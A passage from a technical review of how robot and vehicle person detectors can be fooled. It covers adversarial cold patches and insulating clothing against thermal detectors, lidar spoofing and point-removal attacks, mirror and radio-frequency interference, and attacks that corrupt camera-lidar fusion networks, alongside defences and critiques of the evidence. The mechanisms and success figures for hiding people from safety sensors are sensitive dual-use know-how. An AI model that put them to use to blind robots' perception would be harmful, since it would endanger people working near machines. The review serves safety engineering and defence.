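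The digital tests used a separate pattern optimised for each of the 45 combinations of detector and dataset. Averaged over the nine detectors, the success rate was between 52.59% and 77.90%, depending on the dataset. Results for individual combinations ranged from 12.84% to 97.17%. The pattern is universal in that it does not need refitting for each person, but it works better on some detectors than others. On one dataset, the pattern made for YOLOv3 hid 60.20% of people from Faster R-CNN but only 14.30% from DETR, a transformer-based detector.

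The physical tests used only YOLOv3, on 232 images taken at seven distances from 4.8 to 8.4 m, with 23 to 37 images at each. Every attack succeeded up to 6 m, and 85.29% succeeded at 8.4 m. The seven rates average about 95% when weighted by the number of images. The paper reports a slightly lower overall figure and does not explain the difference.

The result is more convincing because the threshold was 0.5, which is harder for an attacker to get below than the 0.7 in the coat experiments. It also helps that the success rate counts only people the detector finds without the attack, which should exclude ordinary misses.

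The result is also less convincing because Hu and colleagues do not say how many people wore the patches. If only one or two did, the 232 images amount to far fewer independent tests. The patches sat inside a transparent raincoat, to make their layout visible in photographs, and the raincoat itself may dim the body's heat. Hu and colleagues report no control images of someone in the raincoat alone, or with the patches in random places, so we can't tell how much the optimised pattern contributed.

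| Physical test | People and images | Distance | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | Several people, 1,853 frames per condition | 3–15 m | Average precision down 34.48% | Blank board: down 14.91% |
| Insulating garment, 2022 | 5 people, 900 frames per condition | 3–7 m | Average precision down 64.6% | Random pattern: down 28.3% |
| Insulating coat, 2026 | 8 people, 2,000 images per condition | 3–7 m | 80.11% missed indoors, 76.85% outdoors | Random pattern: 26.53% and 23.03% |
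| Universal cold patches, 2026 | Number of people not stated, 232 images | 4.8–8.4 m | 92.59% missed | None reported |

Another reason for caution is that some attacks worked better physically than in simulation. Physical attacks normally do worse, because cloth folds and the camera adds noise. The insulating coat followed this pattern, falling from 86.38% in simulation to 80.11% indoors. But the universal patches rose from 62.42% in the main digital test against YOLOv3 to 92.59% physically, and the warm and cold blocks of 2023 also did much better in physical tests than on digital images. Something in the physical set-ups must have made people easier to hide, perhaps the size of the real patches or the choice of scenes.

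Digital comparisons by Hu and colleagues suggest that the exact pattern matters less than one might expect. Their optimiser reached 62.42%, while a random search through the same kind of shapes reached 55.41%. (A random search keeps the best of many random candidates, so it is a stronger baseline than a single random pattern.) Using the warmest grey level instead of the coldest still gave 51.59%. Heat maps of the network's internal activity show a strong response to the torso in ordinary images and a weak, scattered one when the patches are present. This fits the explanation that irregular patches, whether cold or warm, break up the continuous warm shape the detector depends on.

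The researchers tested two types of defence, both digitally, on the dataset where the attack's success rate had reached 86.21%. Software that tries to paint over the disturbed areas lowered the rate to 66.09%. Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from images that contain the attack, lowered it to 28.16%. When they optimised a new pattern against the retrained detector, the rate rose, but only to 36.89%.

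The same defence, adversarial training, did little against the insulating coat. It was the best of nine defences that Zhu and colleagues tested in simulation, but it reduced the success rate only from 86.38% to 75.10%. The training mix may explain why it worked less well than in the universal-patch study. Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine clean ones, because a larger share lowered average precision on ordinary people by more than 10%. The universal-patch study mixed attacked and clean images at 5 to 1 but does not report how well the retrained detector finds people in ordinary clothes. Without that figure, the drop to 28.16% is hard to judge, because a robot must not become worse at detecting ordinary people.

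### Failures without an attacker

Thermal detectors also miss people who aren't trying to hide. In the coat experiments, YOLOv9 missed about one in 14 people in ordinary clothes indoors and one in 12 outdoors, though all were within 7 m. Some of these misses are due to the threshold of 0.7, but the conditions were otherwise favourable.

The contrast formula shows what happens in less favourable ones. The temperatures below are illustrative.

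| Situation | Surface | Surroundings | Contrast (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket in a normal room | 30 °C | 20 °C | 57 |
| Light clothing in a hot hall | 33 °C | 30 °C | 18 |
| The same person in front of a warm panel | 33 °C | 33 °C | 0 |
| The same person in front of a hotter wall | 33 °C | 40 °C | −45 |
| Thick coat in a cold store | −15 °C | −20 °C | 18 |
| Metallised protective suit in a normal room | 30 °C | 20 °C | 6 |

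A person's outline fades in a thermal image as the surroundings approach body temperature. When the surroundings are hotter than the person, the outline returns, but the person appears dark against a bright background. A network trained only on bright people may not recognise a dark one. Most of the attack studies use a thermal dataset recorded on streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California, between November and May, so it probably contains few such scenes. Heat also makes the insulating coat less effective. Zhu and colleagues note that above about 30 °C the insulated areas are nearly as warm as the rest of the body, and the pattern loses its contrast. This does little to help detection, because the person loses contrast with the background at the same time.

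Thick clothing has a similar effect in the cold. Good insulation keeps the outside of a coat close to the air temperature, and Bie and colleagues saw this on people's upper bodies in their winter images. Cold surfaces also emit less radiation, so a one-degree difference in temperature changes the amount emitted by about a third less at −20 °C than at 20 °C. The face often stays bright unless a mask or hood covers it.

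The 2022 test of a fully insulated garment comes closest to measuring this effect. The garment reduced average precision by 22.8%, compared with 4.0% for ordinary clothes. But real work clothing has padded panels, pockets, tool belts and harnesses, which leave some areas warmer than others. The random patterns in the 2026 experiments may be a better model for it. Although unoptimised, they raised the indoor miss rate from 7.12% to 26.53%. Neither study reports recordings from a factory or a cold store, so these figures only suggest how large the problem might be there.

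Metallised suits, which protect workers from radiant heat, cause detectors to fail for a different reason. The suits emit little thermal radiation and reflect their surroundings. In a cool room, the wearer is nearly invisible to a thermal camera. Next to a furnace, parts of the suit reflect the furnace and appear bright, while other parts reflect the floor. This produces the kind of irregular pattern that the attacks create on purpose.

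Hot machinery can hide people even when it isn't directly behind them, because many thermal cameras spread the range of temperatures in view over 256 grey levels. In a scene that runs from 15 to 40 °C, a person 10 °C warmer than the background differs from it by about 100 levels. If a 200 °C pipe comes into view and the camera stretches the scale to include it, the difference falls to about 14. Better scaling methods reduce this loss of contrast. Motors and heaters of roughly human size can also cause false alarms, and an operator who raises the detection threshold to get rid of them will miss more people.

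Ordinary window glass lets visible light through but blocks long-wave infrared. A thermal camera pointed at a glass door or a forklift's windscreen mostly records the temperature of the glass, so it can't detect someone about to walk through the door or the driver behind the windscreen. Glass also reflects a little infrared, and polished metal reflects a great deal, so a polished steel cabinet can show the reflection of a person standing elsewhere. The detector may then report a person in the wrong place while the real one is outside the camera's field of view.

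## How depth cameras and lidar fail to show a person

Depth cameras and lidar measure how far away each surface is, so a person in front of a wall stands out by being closer, whether or not they are warmer than the wall. These sensors can still fail to show a person if too little usable light comes back from the body. Even when enough light comes back, the network may not recognise the shape.

### How the sensors obtain distance

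A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and software finds matching spots and measures the shift between them. If the lenses are *B* metres apart and have a focal length of *f* pixels, a shift of *d* pixels means a distance of

distance = *f* × *B* / *d*

If a stereo camera's lenses are 10 cm apart and its focal length is 600 pixels, a person 2 m away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images, and a person 10 m away shifts by 6. A matching error of half a pixel changes the measured distance by about 3 cm at 2 m and about 80 cm at 10 m.

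Stereo matching fails on blank surfaces, such as a white wall or plain overalls, because every spot looks like its neighbours. Some depth cameras therefore project a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene. Others use a projector and a single lens, and calculate distance from how far each dot has moved from its expected position.

A time-of-flight camera sends out infrared light, and each pixel measures how long the light takes to come back. Most lidars do the same with narrow laser pulses that scan the scene. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, give the relation as

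distance = ½ × *c* × (τ₁ − τ₀)

where *c* is the speed of light, τ₀ is the time at which the pulse leaves and τ₁ the time at which its echo arrives. Light takes about 33 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to reach a person 5 m away and return. A timing error of 1 nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm.

Many time-of-flight cameras emit light that brightens and dims at a fixed frequency, and calculate its travel time from how far the returning light's cycle lags behind the emitted one. At 20 million cycles per second, the distance reading starts again from zero every 7.5 m, so a person at 8.5 m can appear to be at 1 m. Cameras that alternate between two frequencies can resolve most of these errors.

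### Why a printed pattern doesn't change the measured shape

A pattern printed on cloth changes how much light the cloth reflects, but not how long the light takes to return. Between a stereo camera's two images, the print shifts by the same amount as the cloth, and its detail makes the images easier to match. The patch that Thys and colleagues held in front of the body would therefore appear in depth data as a flat board, whatever was printed on it.

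Printed patterns can still affect these sensors in minor ways. Regular stripes can make stereo software match the wrong stripe and calculate the wrong distance. Ink that absorbs infrared weakens the return and may leave holes in the data. Lidar also records the strength of each return, and some detectors use it as an input, so a print could slightly affect them too.

This protection applies only to distances that a sensor measures. Some systems use a network to estimate depth from a single colour image, and a printed pattern can mislead that network. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a patch that caused an average depth error of more than 6 m. The attack succeeded in 93% of cases against 3D object detection based on those estimates.

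An attacker can fool a detector that uses a depth camera or lidar by either corrupting the distance measurements or changing the shape that the network has to recognise. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) cites an example of a changed shape, in which a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the car from lidar detectors 80% of the time. To hide in the same way, a person would have to carry or wear a solid object, which is harder to disguise than a printed shirt.

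### How many lidar points fall on a person

Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so fewer of them hit a person who is further away. The Velodyne VLP-16, which many of the attack studies use, has 16 beams spread over 30° vertically, or one every 2°. As it spins, each beam takes a measurement every 0.2°. Suppose a robot carries this lidar 0.85 m above the floor, and treat a person as an upright board 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide. At a distance of *r* metres, the board covers

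- 2 × arctan(0.85 / *r*) vertically
- 2 × arctan(0.25 / *r*) horizontally.

A person 5 m away spans 19.3° vertically and 5.7° horizontally, so 10 lidar beams hit them about 29 times each. At 30 m, the person spans 3.2° by 1.0°, and 2 beams hit them about 5 times each.

| Distance | Beams that hit | Hits per beam | Points on the person | Gap between beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 | 29 | 290 | 17 cm |
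| 10 m | 4 | 14 | 56 | 35 cm |
| 20 m | 2 | 7 | 14 | 70 cm |
| 30 m | 2 | 5 | 10 | 105 cm |

A real body has gaps and rounded edges, so the true numbers are somewhat lower. At 30 m, one beam crosses the chest and the other the shins, so the points show almost nothing of the body's shape. Those ten points are close to the minimum of seven that Linder and colleagues required before they scored a person. A lidar with 64 beams over the same 30° would put about 35 points on the person at that distance.

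People very close to the robot can also be hard to detect. The lowest beam slopes down by 15° and reaches the floor 3.2 m away, so every beam passes over someone lying on the floor within about 2 m of the robot, if their body is 30 cm high.

Lidars and their software also discard returns from very close range, which often come from the sensor's casing or the vehicle itself. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, found that the Velodyne VLP-16 discards everything within 40 cm. The driving system Baidu Apollo extends this to 90 cm by default, and Autoware, another driving system, ignores everything within 2 m for one larger Velodyne model. A car with a lidar on its roof loses little this way, but a robot with the same settings would delete the points of a person within arm's reach.

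### When a network uses colour as well as depth

Depth cameras often supply a colour image too. Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, tested whether a network that uses both depth and colour is harder to fool. Their network classifies objects, such as balls and cereal boxes, rather than detecting people.

The network uses mid fusion. Its input is an image that encodes which way each part of the surface faces, not raw distances, so it works with the object's shape rather than its distance. Zheng and colleagues trained it on two datasets, one with 300 household objects from several viewpoints and one with cluttered indoor scenes.

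| Input | Accuracy, household objects | Accuracy, cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and depth | 95.04% | 91.51% |
| Colour only | 88.70% | 87.02% |
| Depth only | 82.03% | 40.35% |

Depth improved accuracy on ordinary images but gave little protection against attacks. When Zheng and colleagues made small changes to every pixel of both the colour and depth images, the fused network's accuracy fell to zero. Changing only the colour image had the same effect, while attacks on the depth image alone needed larger changes. When they put patches on the colour image alone, the fused network did only slightly better than an ordinary colour network, even though its unaltered depth input still showed the object's true shape.

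Zheng and colleagues conclude that networks using colour, with or without depth, are more sensitive to small input changes than networks using depth alone. To explain this, they compared the outputs of each network's layers. These outputs were more alike in the depth network, which they take as a sign that it had learned a simpler function, one whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. They present this link as a conjecture and don't test it separately. They also changed the depth images digitally, so the results don't show how hard it would be to produce the same changes with a real object.

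Using depth alone makes the network much less accurate. Many objects in the cluttered scenes have nearly the same shape, such as a ball and an orange. People have a more distinctive shape than oranges, so a depth-only person detector might lose less accuracy, but it could still confuse a person with a mannequin or a coat on a stand.

Zheng and colleagues also built a defence that rejects unusual inputs. For each class, they averaged the network's internal features over the training images. The system rejects an image if its features are too far from the average of the class that the network predicts:

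reject if ‖features − class average‖ > β

The defence used a threshold β, set so that the system rejects 10% of unaltered images. Accuracy then fell more slowly under attack, even when the attack took the defence into account. The defence worked better than adversarial training, which brought only a small improvement. But large enough changes still reduced accuracy to zero, and large patches moved an image's features so close to the average of the wrong class that the system accepted the image.

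These accuracy figures count a rejection under attack as a correct answer. That suits a robot that stops whenever the system rejects an image, but at 10 images per second, rejecting 10% of ordinary images would cause about one false stop per second. The method would also need changes to help a person detector, because a detector that misses someone produces no "person" prediction whose features could be checked.

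Published tests of depth-based person detectors under attack seem scarce. A related study, *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting* (2019), uses depth to find the pixels that an attacker has altered in images of crowds. To detect tampering with the depth data itself, it compares each pixel's depth with the smallest and largest depths recorded at that pixel in the training data. This check classified more than 90% of pixels correctly, even when the changes were very small. But it needs a fixed camera, because each pixel's normal range of depths changes constantly on a moving robot.

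The evidence that depth makes person detection harder to fool is therefore indirect. We can't tell from it how often a depth-based detector would miss a person who was trying to hide.

### Injecting and removing lidar returns

A lidar normally keeps only the strongest return from each direction. An attacker who sends a stronger pulse towards the sensor can therefore replace a true point with a false one. Early studies used this to make detectors report objects that weren't there. Hau and colleagues used it to hide objects by moving some of the points on a person to random positions further away along the same beams.

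The attack was simulated on 3,769 scenes from the KITTI driving recordings, with at most 200 false points per object, the number earlier studies had achieved with real equipment. The attacker needs to know where the person is but nothing about the detector. With 200 false points, recall for pedestrians and cyclists fell below 25% on both detectors tested, PointRCNN and Point-GNN. The table shows average precision for pedestrians at KITTI's medium level of difficulty.

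| False points | PointRCNN | Point-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.9 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 43.0 | 70.3 |
| 60 | 32.0 | 48.1 |
| 200 | 19.0 | 26.6 |

Even without an attack, lidar detectors detect pedestrians less accurately than cars. PointRCNN scored higher on cars, at 78.6, even though the test for cars required a tighter box. The attack was most effective on pedestrians and cyclists more than 11 m away, because 200 false points can replace everything the lidar records of a distant person but only part of what it records of a nearby one. A slow robot that only has to detect people within a few metres would have been relatively safe from this attack.

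#### Removing people from a real sensor

Cao and colleagues overcame this limit with a real VLP-16. They placed the false returns so close to the lidar that the sensor or its software discarded them. Since the lidar had already dropped the weaker genuine returns, no points remained in those directions. Indoors, they could erase every point across a horizontal angle of about 45°.

In an outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a stationary vehicle, 4 m in front of the lidar, while the attack device stood 8 m from the lidar. All of the pedestrian's points disappeared for about 17 seconds, or about 170 consecutive scans at the usual 10 scans per second. The tracker described earlier drops a person after 6 missed scans. Even a robot that stops for any occupied space, without having to recognise a person, would have had no points from the pedestrian to react to.

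Cao and colleagues also put the lidar on a robot vacuum cleaner that moved at 0.1 m/s towards a pedestrian 5 m away. The attack removed every point in 85.4% of cases and at least 90% of the points in 95.9%. The robot's movement made aiming harder, and some frames still contained part of the person. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a robot working near people, although a warehouse vehicle moves much faster.

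An attacker can make a detector miss a person by removing only some of the person's lidar points. In digital tests on 100 KITTI pedestrians, hiding the whole person required an attack angle of 8°, but Apollo's detector failed at 3° and another detector, PointPillars, at 2°. In physical tests at up to 10 m, the attack weakened with distance and worked less well by day than at night.

The sudden absence of points can reveal the attack. Cao and colleagues propose a check based on the directions in which points are missing. On simulated and real attack data, it detected every attack and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of ordinary cases.

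#### What newer lidars resist

The VLP-16 is an old design with a predictable firing pattern. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared nine lidars, including newer models with two features that make spoofing harder. Randomised timing makes it hard to predict when the next pulse will leave. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends pulses in pairs separated by a particular interval and accepts only returns with that interval. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also rejects many false pulses.

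These features block attacks that have to follow the lidar's firing pattern. Of the nine lidars, Sato and colleagues could inject a chosen shape, such as a person, only on the VLP-16. The kind of removal attack that Cao and colleagues used also failed on the newer models. But a cruder attack, which floods the sensor with pulses and needs no synchronisation, could still hide objects from newer lidars. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), it can erase almost all points across 80°.

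Randomised timing doesn't fully prevent false objects either. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors.

Fingerprinting at first gave good protection against flooding. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented a new version of the flooding attack that also defeated fingerprinting, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. It removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high on three commercial lidars. Their equipment could aim from 110 m away at a car driving at 60 km/h. In the driving tests, the earlier flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was within its braking distance of 20 m. The new version succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away.

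The objects hidden in those driving tests were vehicles, so the results don't directly measure how often a person would disappear. But a person should be easier to erase, because a person covers a smaller angle and produces fewer points. In the digital tests by Cao and colleagues, removing a pedestrian required an angle of 8°, while removing a vehicle required 24°.

More elaborate fingerprints would be harder to imitate, but sending twice as many pulses doubles the laser power, which could make the lidar unsafe for people's eyes. Weaker pulses would avoid this but reduce the range.

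A prototype chip by Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keeps to two pulses but makes them harder to imitate. It randomly varies both the interval between the pulses and the ratio of their strengths. The chip is designed to accept a return only if

|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

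where τ and ε are small tolerances. A dark or distant surface weakens both pulses equally, so a genuine return keeps its ratio. In a test with a pedestrian 40 m away, flooding erased every point when this check was off. With the check on, 73% of the points survived. If the surviving points are spread over the whole body, that should leave a recognisable shape at close range, but perhaps not at 40 m, where there are few points to begin with.

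Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than on the chip during the scan. They tested only one type of attack, indoors, and say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) states that the protective features in existing lidars don't reliably prevent missed pedestrians. Once a lidar reduces the returning light to points, the false points created by jamming are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. The paper therefore tries to recover the scene from the complete record of the returning light, which most lidars discard.

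False data in one scan can also affect a detector's later results. Many recent detectors combine several scans to fill in sparse objects, so a corrupted scan stays in their memory. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates injection and removal attacks on Waymo's driving recordings, includes such detectors for this reason.

#### Interference with the electronics

Jin and colleagues attacked the lidar's circuits with radio-frequency interference instead of light. Across five commercial lidars, they could distort distances by up to 10 cm, remove points, add false ones or shut down the sensor, although not every effect worked on every model. They could hide an object from 5 m away without precise aiming. The lidars were vulnerable even though manufacturers design and test them to withstand ordinary electrical interference.

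Some of these attacks disturb the sensors that monitor the lidar's own condition, such as its temperature, so the lidar reacts as if it had a fault. Checking returning pulses for a fingerprint doesn't prevent this, because the interference never passes through the optics. A shutdown is less dangerous than a stream of plausible scans with a person missing, because it is easy to notice and a robot can stop when the data stop arriving.

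### Clothing and surfaces that return too little or too much light

Ordinary surfaces can cause similar gaps. Cloth scatters light in all directions, and the share that reaches the sensor falls with the square of the distance:

strength of the return ∝ reflectivity / distance²

The maximum range should therefore grow with the square root of the reflectivity. A surface that reflects 10% of the light should be detectable at a third of the range of one that reflects 90%. Nonaka and colleagues measured a range of 120 m for a 90% target and 50 m for a 10% target, which is more than the 40 m the rule predicts.

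For very dark cloth that reflects 2%, the same rule gives a range of about 20 m, which is still enough for a slow robot. A depth camera has less margin because it spreads its light over the whole scene. If its range is 5 m for a target that reflects 90%, its range for the dark cloth is about 75 cm. A person in black trousers might then appear without legs. People can't tell by eye which black clothes will cause this, because some black dyes reflect near-infrared light well and others absorb it.

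A shiny surface acts like a mirror and reflects most of the light in another direction. The sensor may get nothing back, or it may detect whatever the light hits next. Suppose a polished steel door is 3 m from the robot, and the beam bounces off it onto a person 2 m from the door. The lidar measures 5 m and places the person behind the door, while the door may be missing from the data. A metallised suit could cause gaps in the data for the same reason.

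*MirrorDrift* (2026) cites an experiment in which highly reflective objects changed the measured distance and made detectors miss objects. It also notes that reflections can create false points without an attacker. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), other researchers have used a flat mirror to hide real obstacles and create false ones. Checks for pulses from other sources don't detect this attack, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own light.

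Clear glass lets most of a lidar's light through, so a lidar, unlike a thermal camera, can often detect someone behind a glass door, although it may miss the door. When the beam hits the glass head-on, the glass can reflect more light back to the sensor than the person does. A lidar that keeps only the strongest return then misses the person in those directions. Many lidars can record two returns per pulse, which helps with glass and with partly hidden people, but they usually record only one by default.

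Retroreflective strips on safety vests cause the opposite problem: they send light straight back to its source, so the return is far stronger than from ordinary cloth and can overload the receiver. The measured distance may then be wrong, and stray light inside the sensor can create false points around the strip. In a time-of-flight camera, overexposed pixels may have no valid distance. A lidar should still receive usable returns from the rest of the vest, so it seems unlikely to miss the person completely at close range. At 20 m or more, only a few points fall on the person, and losing those on the chest could affect detection. How much the strips affect person detection is uncertain, even though such vests are common where robots and people work together.

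### Fog, dust, sunlight and other sensors

Fog weakens the sensor's light on the way to the person and again on the way back. In fog that limits visibility to 50 m, light loses about 6% of its strength per metre. A return from a person at 5 m is about 55% as strong as in clear air, and one from 30 m is about 3% as strong. Thick steam that reduces visibility to 5 m would leave about 0.25% of the clear-air signal from a person at 5 m.

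Droplets also reflect some light, which creates points in mid-air. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* predicts that fog makes lidar detect objects that aren't there, which is true of light fog. In dense fog, lidar can also miss people. Software that removes stray points makes this more likely, because a distant person and a patch of fog can both appear as a few scattered points.

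Airborne dust, such as that from sawing wood or emptying flour sacks, has similar effects. Dust that settles on the sensor's window is a more persistent problem because it weakens every return from the directions it covers. If the robot treats a direction without returns as empty space, it may drive towards someone it can't detect.

Sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths that lidars and depth cameras use, so it can wash out a projected dot pattern and add noise to time-of-flight measurements. A depth camera that works well in a warehouse may therefore fail at an open loading door. A stereo camera without a projector usually works better in bright light but still needs some light. Nonaka and colleagues report that their lidar tolerates 30,000 lux, but this figure comes from simulations, and direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux.

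Sensors can also interfere with one another. The dot patterns of two depth cameras may overlap, and a lidar may register another lidar's pulse as its own. This usually adds scattered false points, but a strong pulse from another lidar can replace a true return, as an attacker's pulse can. Randomised timing makes this unlikely to recur in the same direction scan after scan. A fleet of identical robots with neither randomised timing nor fingerprinting is at greater risk, because its lidars all fire at nearly the same rate and two can stay synchronised for many scans.

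## How a fused network can be misled through one sensor

When something blinds or deceives one sensor, a fused network still receives correct data from the other. Whether it then detects the person depends on how its layers combine the two inputs. Experiments since 2020 show that fusion often reduces the effect of an attack on one sensor, but that a strong attack on either the camera or the lidar can hide an object that the other sensor records correctly.

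### From two sensors to one score

Suppose a car with several cameras and a roof lidar approaches a pedestrian. The networks that Cheng and colleagues attacked mostly process the data in four steps.

1. **Encoding.** One set of layers extracts features from the images, and a separate set does the same for the lidar points.
2. **Alignment.** Camera features belong to directions, while lidar features belong to positions in space. Many networks therefore convert both to an overhead map divided into cells. To place a camera feature on the map, the network has to estimate how far away the surface in that pixel is. Other designs attach image features to individual lidar points, or use layers that learn which parts of the image belong to which candidate object.
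3. **Mixing.** The network combines the two sets of features. Early overhead designs simply stack or add them, which implicitly assumes that the sensors are about equally reliable, as *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026) points out.
4. **Detection.** A single detection head turns the mixed features into boxes, each with a class and a score.

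A mid-fusion network never produces separate camera and lidar answers to compare. According to *SARFusion* (2026), most such networks combine the sensors in a fixed way and rarely adapt to which is more reliable in a given scene. Learned weights determine how much each sensor counts at each location, and *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* describes these weights as "neither characterized nor auditable".

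The network can't require both sensors to detect a person, because often only one does. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps* reports how separate camera and lidar detectors performed on nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings. Both detectors found 28.4% of the labelled pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7%, only the lidar detector found 20.8%, and neither found 37.1%. So for about a third of the pedestrians, a fused network has to report someone whom only one of the two detectors finds.

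These figures also give a rare measurement of how often two detectors miss the same person. Here 37.1% of pedestrians were missed by both, compared with about 29% if the misses were unrelated. The formula given earlier yields a correlation of about 0.3. This could differ for people close to a robot, because the count includes distant people and accepts a detection only if its position is fairly accurate.

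### How one corrupted value can outweigh correct evidence

Take one cell of the overhead map, and reduce each sensor's evidence to a single number. In the training recordings, the camera value is about 1 if the cell contains a person and about 0 if it's empty. The lidar value behaves in the same way. Suppose that training has produced these weights:

total = 2 × camera value + 3 × lidar value − 1.5

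The network converts the total into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). At a threshold of 0.5, it reports a person whenever the total is above 0.

| Situation | Camera value | Lidar value | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Person, both sensors working | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Person, camera in the dark | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Person, no lidar returns | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
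| Person, attack on the camera image | −2 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

This network copes with the loss of either sensor, and the lidar has the larger weight. Even so, any camera value below −0.75 makes it miss the person. A corrupted camera is worse than no camera here, because a missing value adds nothing, while a corrupted one adds a large amount in the wrong direction. (Many networks set negative values to zero between layers. An attacker can then raise a feature that counts against a person, with the same effect.)

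Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it only corrects errors on the training recordings. Camera values in those recordings stay between 0 and 1, and the weights work well in that range. Some developers delete one sensor's data at random during training, but this prepares the network for a value of 0, not −2. Limiting the camera value to its normal range would stop the attack in this example. But a real network has thousands of features, and an attacker can search for a combination that misleads it while keeping each value within its normal range.

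Cheng and colleagues use similar algebra to show how the corruption spreads. Suppose each fused feature is a weighted sum of all the camera and lidar features. If an attack changes one camera feature by Δ, fused feature *i* changes from *c*ᵢ to

*c*ᵢ′ = *c*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ × Δ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of that camera feature in fused feature *i*. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight changes, even though the lidar data are correct. The damage depends on the size of the weights, which vary from network to network.

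### How training favours the easier channel

Training can leave a network heavily dependent on one sensor. A typical training step changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the feature's value. If the network in the example gives a person a score of 0.5, the error is 0.5. If the lidar weight grows first and raises the score to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05, and the correction to the camera weight is a tenth as large. The camera part then improves slowly, even if it could have become very useful.

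Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, measured a related effect in a network whose camera and lidar branches each propose candidate objects. During training, a matching step assigns each real object to the candidate that fits it best, and only that candidate is trained to detect it. Lidar candidates averaged 9.375 matches per training sample, compared with 0.25 for camera candidates. When tested separately, the lidar candidates reached an mAP of 67.75% and the camera candidates 18.44%.

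The camera branch detected objects reasonably well, and its boxes in the flat image were more accurate than the lidar branch's boxes projected onto the same image. But it estimated distance poorly, with an average error of 1.78 m in clear daytime scenes and 3.01 m in rain. Because its boxes were so rarely chosen as matches, the branch had little chance to improve.

Wu and colleagues gave each branch its own training signal and supplied lidar-based distance estimates to the camera branch. They also hid parts of the image while keeping the lidar points there, and hid lidar points elsewhere while keeping the image, so that the network needed both sensors. They report substantial gains in unfamiliar conditions such as rain and darkness, but did not test attacks. *Fusion4CA* (2026) also adds a separate training signal for the camera, because most overhead-map networks rely too heavily on lidar.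 *LiteFusion* (2025) warns that this reliance makes detectors less reliable when a sensor fails.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which delaying the lidar data by one frame cut the mAP of 3D detection by 88.5%. This suggests that the detector relies heavily on lidar, but part of the drop may have occurred simply because a late scan shows moving objects where they were a moment earlier, so the predicted boxes may no longer match the true positions.

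### When fusion softens an attack

The best evidence in favour of fusion comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They built four versions of the YOLOv4 detector, two that use a single sensor and two that fuse camera and lidar. All four draw boxes in the camera image, so their results are comparable. The researchers trained them from scratch, because starting from a network pretrained on images might have made the fused versions ignore the lidar.

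One fused version converts the lidar points to a dense depth image and uses early fusion. The other uses mid fusion, although Wang and colleagues call it late fusion.

On 202 unaltered scenes from Waymo's driving recordings, early fusion reached an mAP of 0.361 and mid fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the lidar alone. The researchers then attacked one sensor at a time by slightly changing pixel colours or slightly moving lidar points. Some attacks could alter the whole image or point cloud, and others only the areas occupied by cars.

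The fused networks were generally more accurate under attack than the networks that used only the attacked sensor. The advantage was largest for early fusion under whole-image attacks and for both fused networks under lidar attacks. Early fusion clearly outperformed mid fusion only against whole-image attacks. Image changes designed for one network did less damage when applied to another, so an attacker without access to the target network would probably do worse.

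These networks detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but the local attacks changed only cars, and there are no separate scores for pedestrians. The results therefore support a general benefit of fusion against small changes, but don't show how large it is for people.

#### Training on attacked data

Wang and colleagues next tried adversarial training, first with attacks on one channel. Training the early-fusion network on whole-image attacks reduced its mAP on unaltered scenes from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the network less robust to image attacks, except very strong ones, against which every version did badly. One trained network drew a box that contained a car but was far too large for it. The camera-only network had this problem to a lesser extent, and the training made it more robust to moderate attacks.

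Training on lidar attacks did less harm, lowering the early-fusion score on unaltered scenes to 0.301, and it improved robustness to attacks on the whole point cloud. But when the attack could move only points on cars, which is closer to what a real attacker could do, the original network was more robust than any of the retrained ones.

Training on attacks against one channel usually weakened a network's resistance to attacks on the other. The loss was large when the researchers trained on whole-image attacks and then attacked the lidar. It was smaller when they trained on lidar attacks and then attacked the image, and one mid-fusion network lost almost no resistance.

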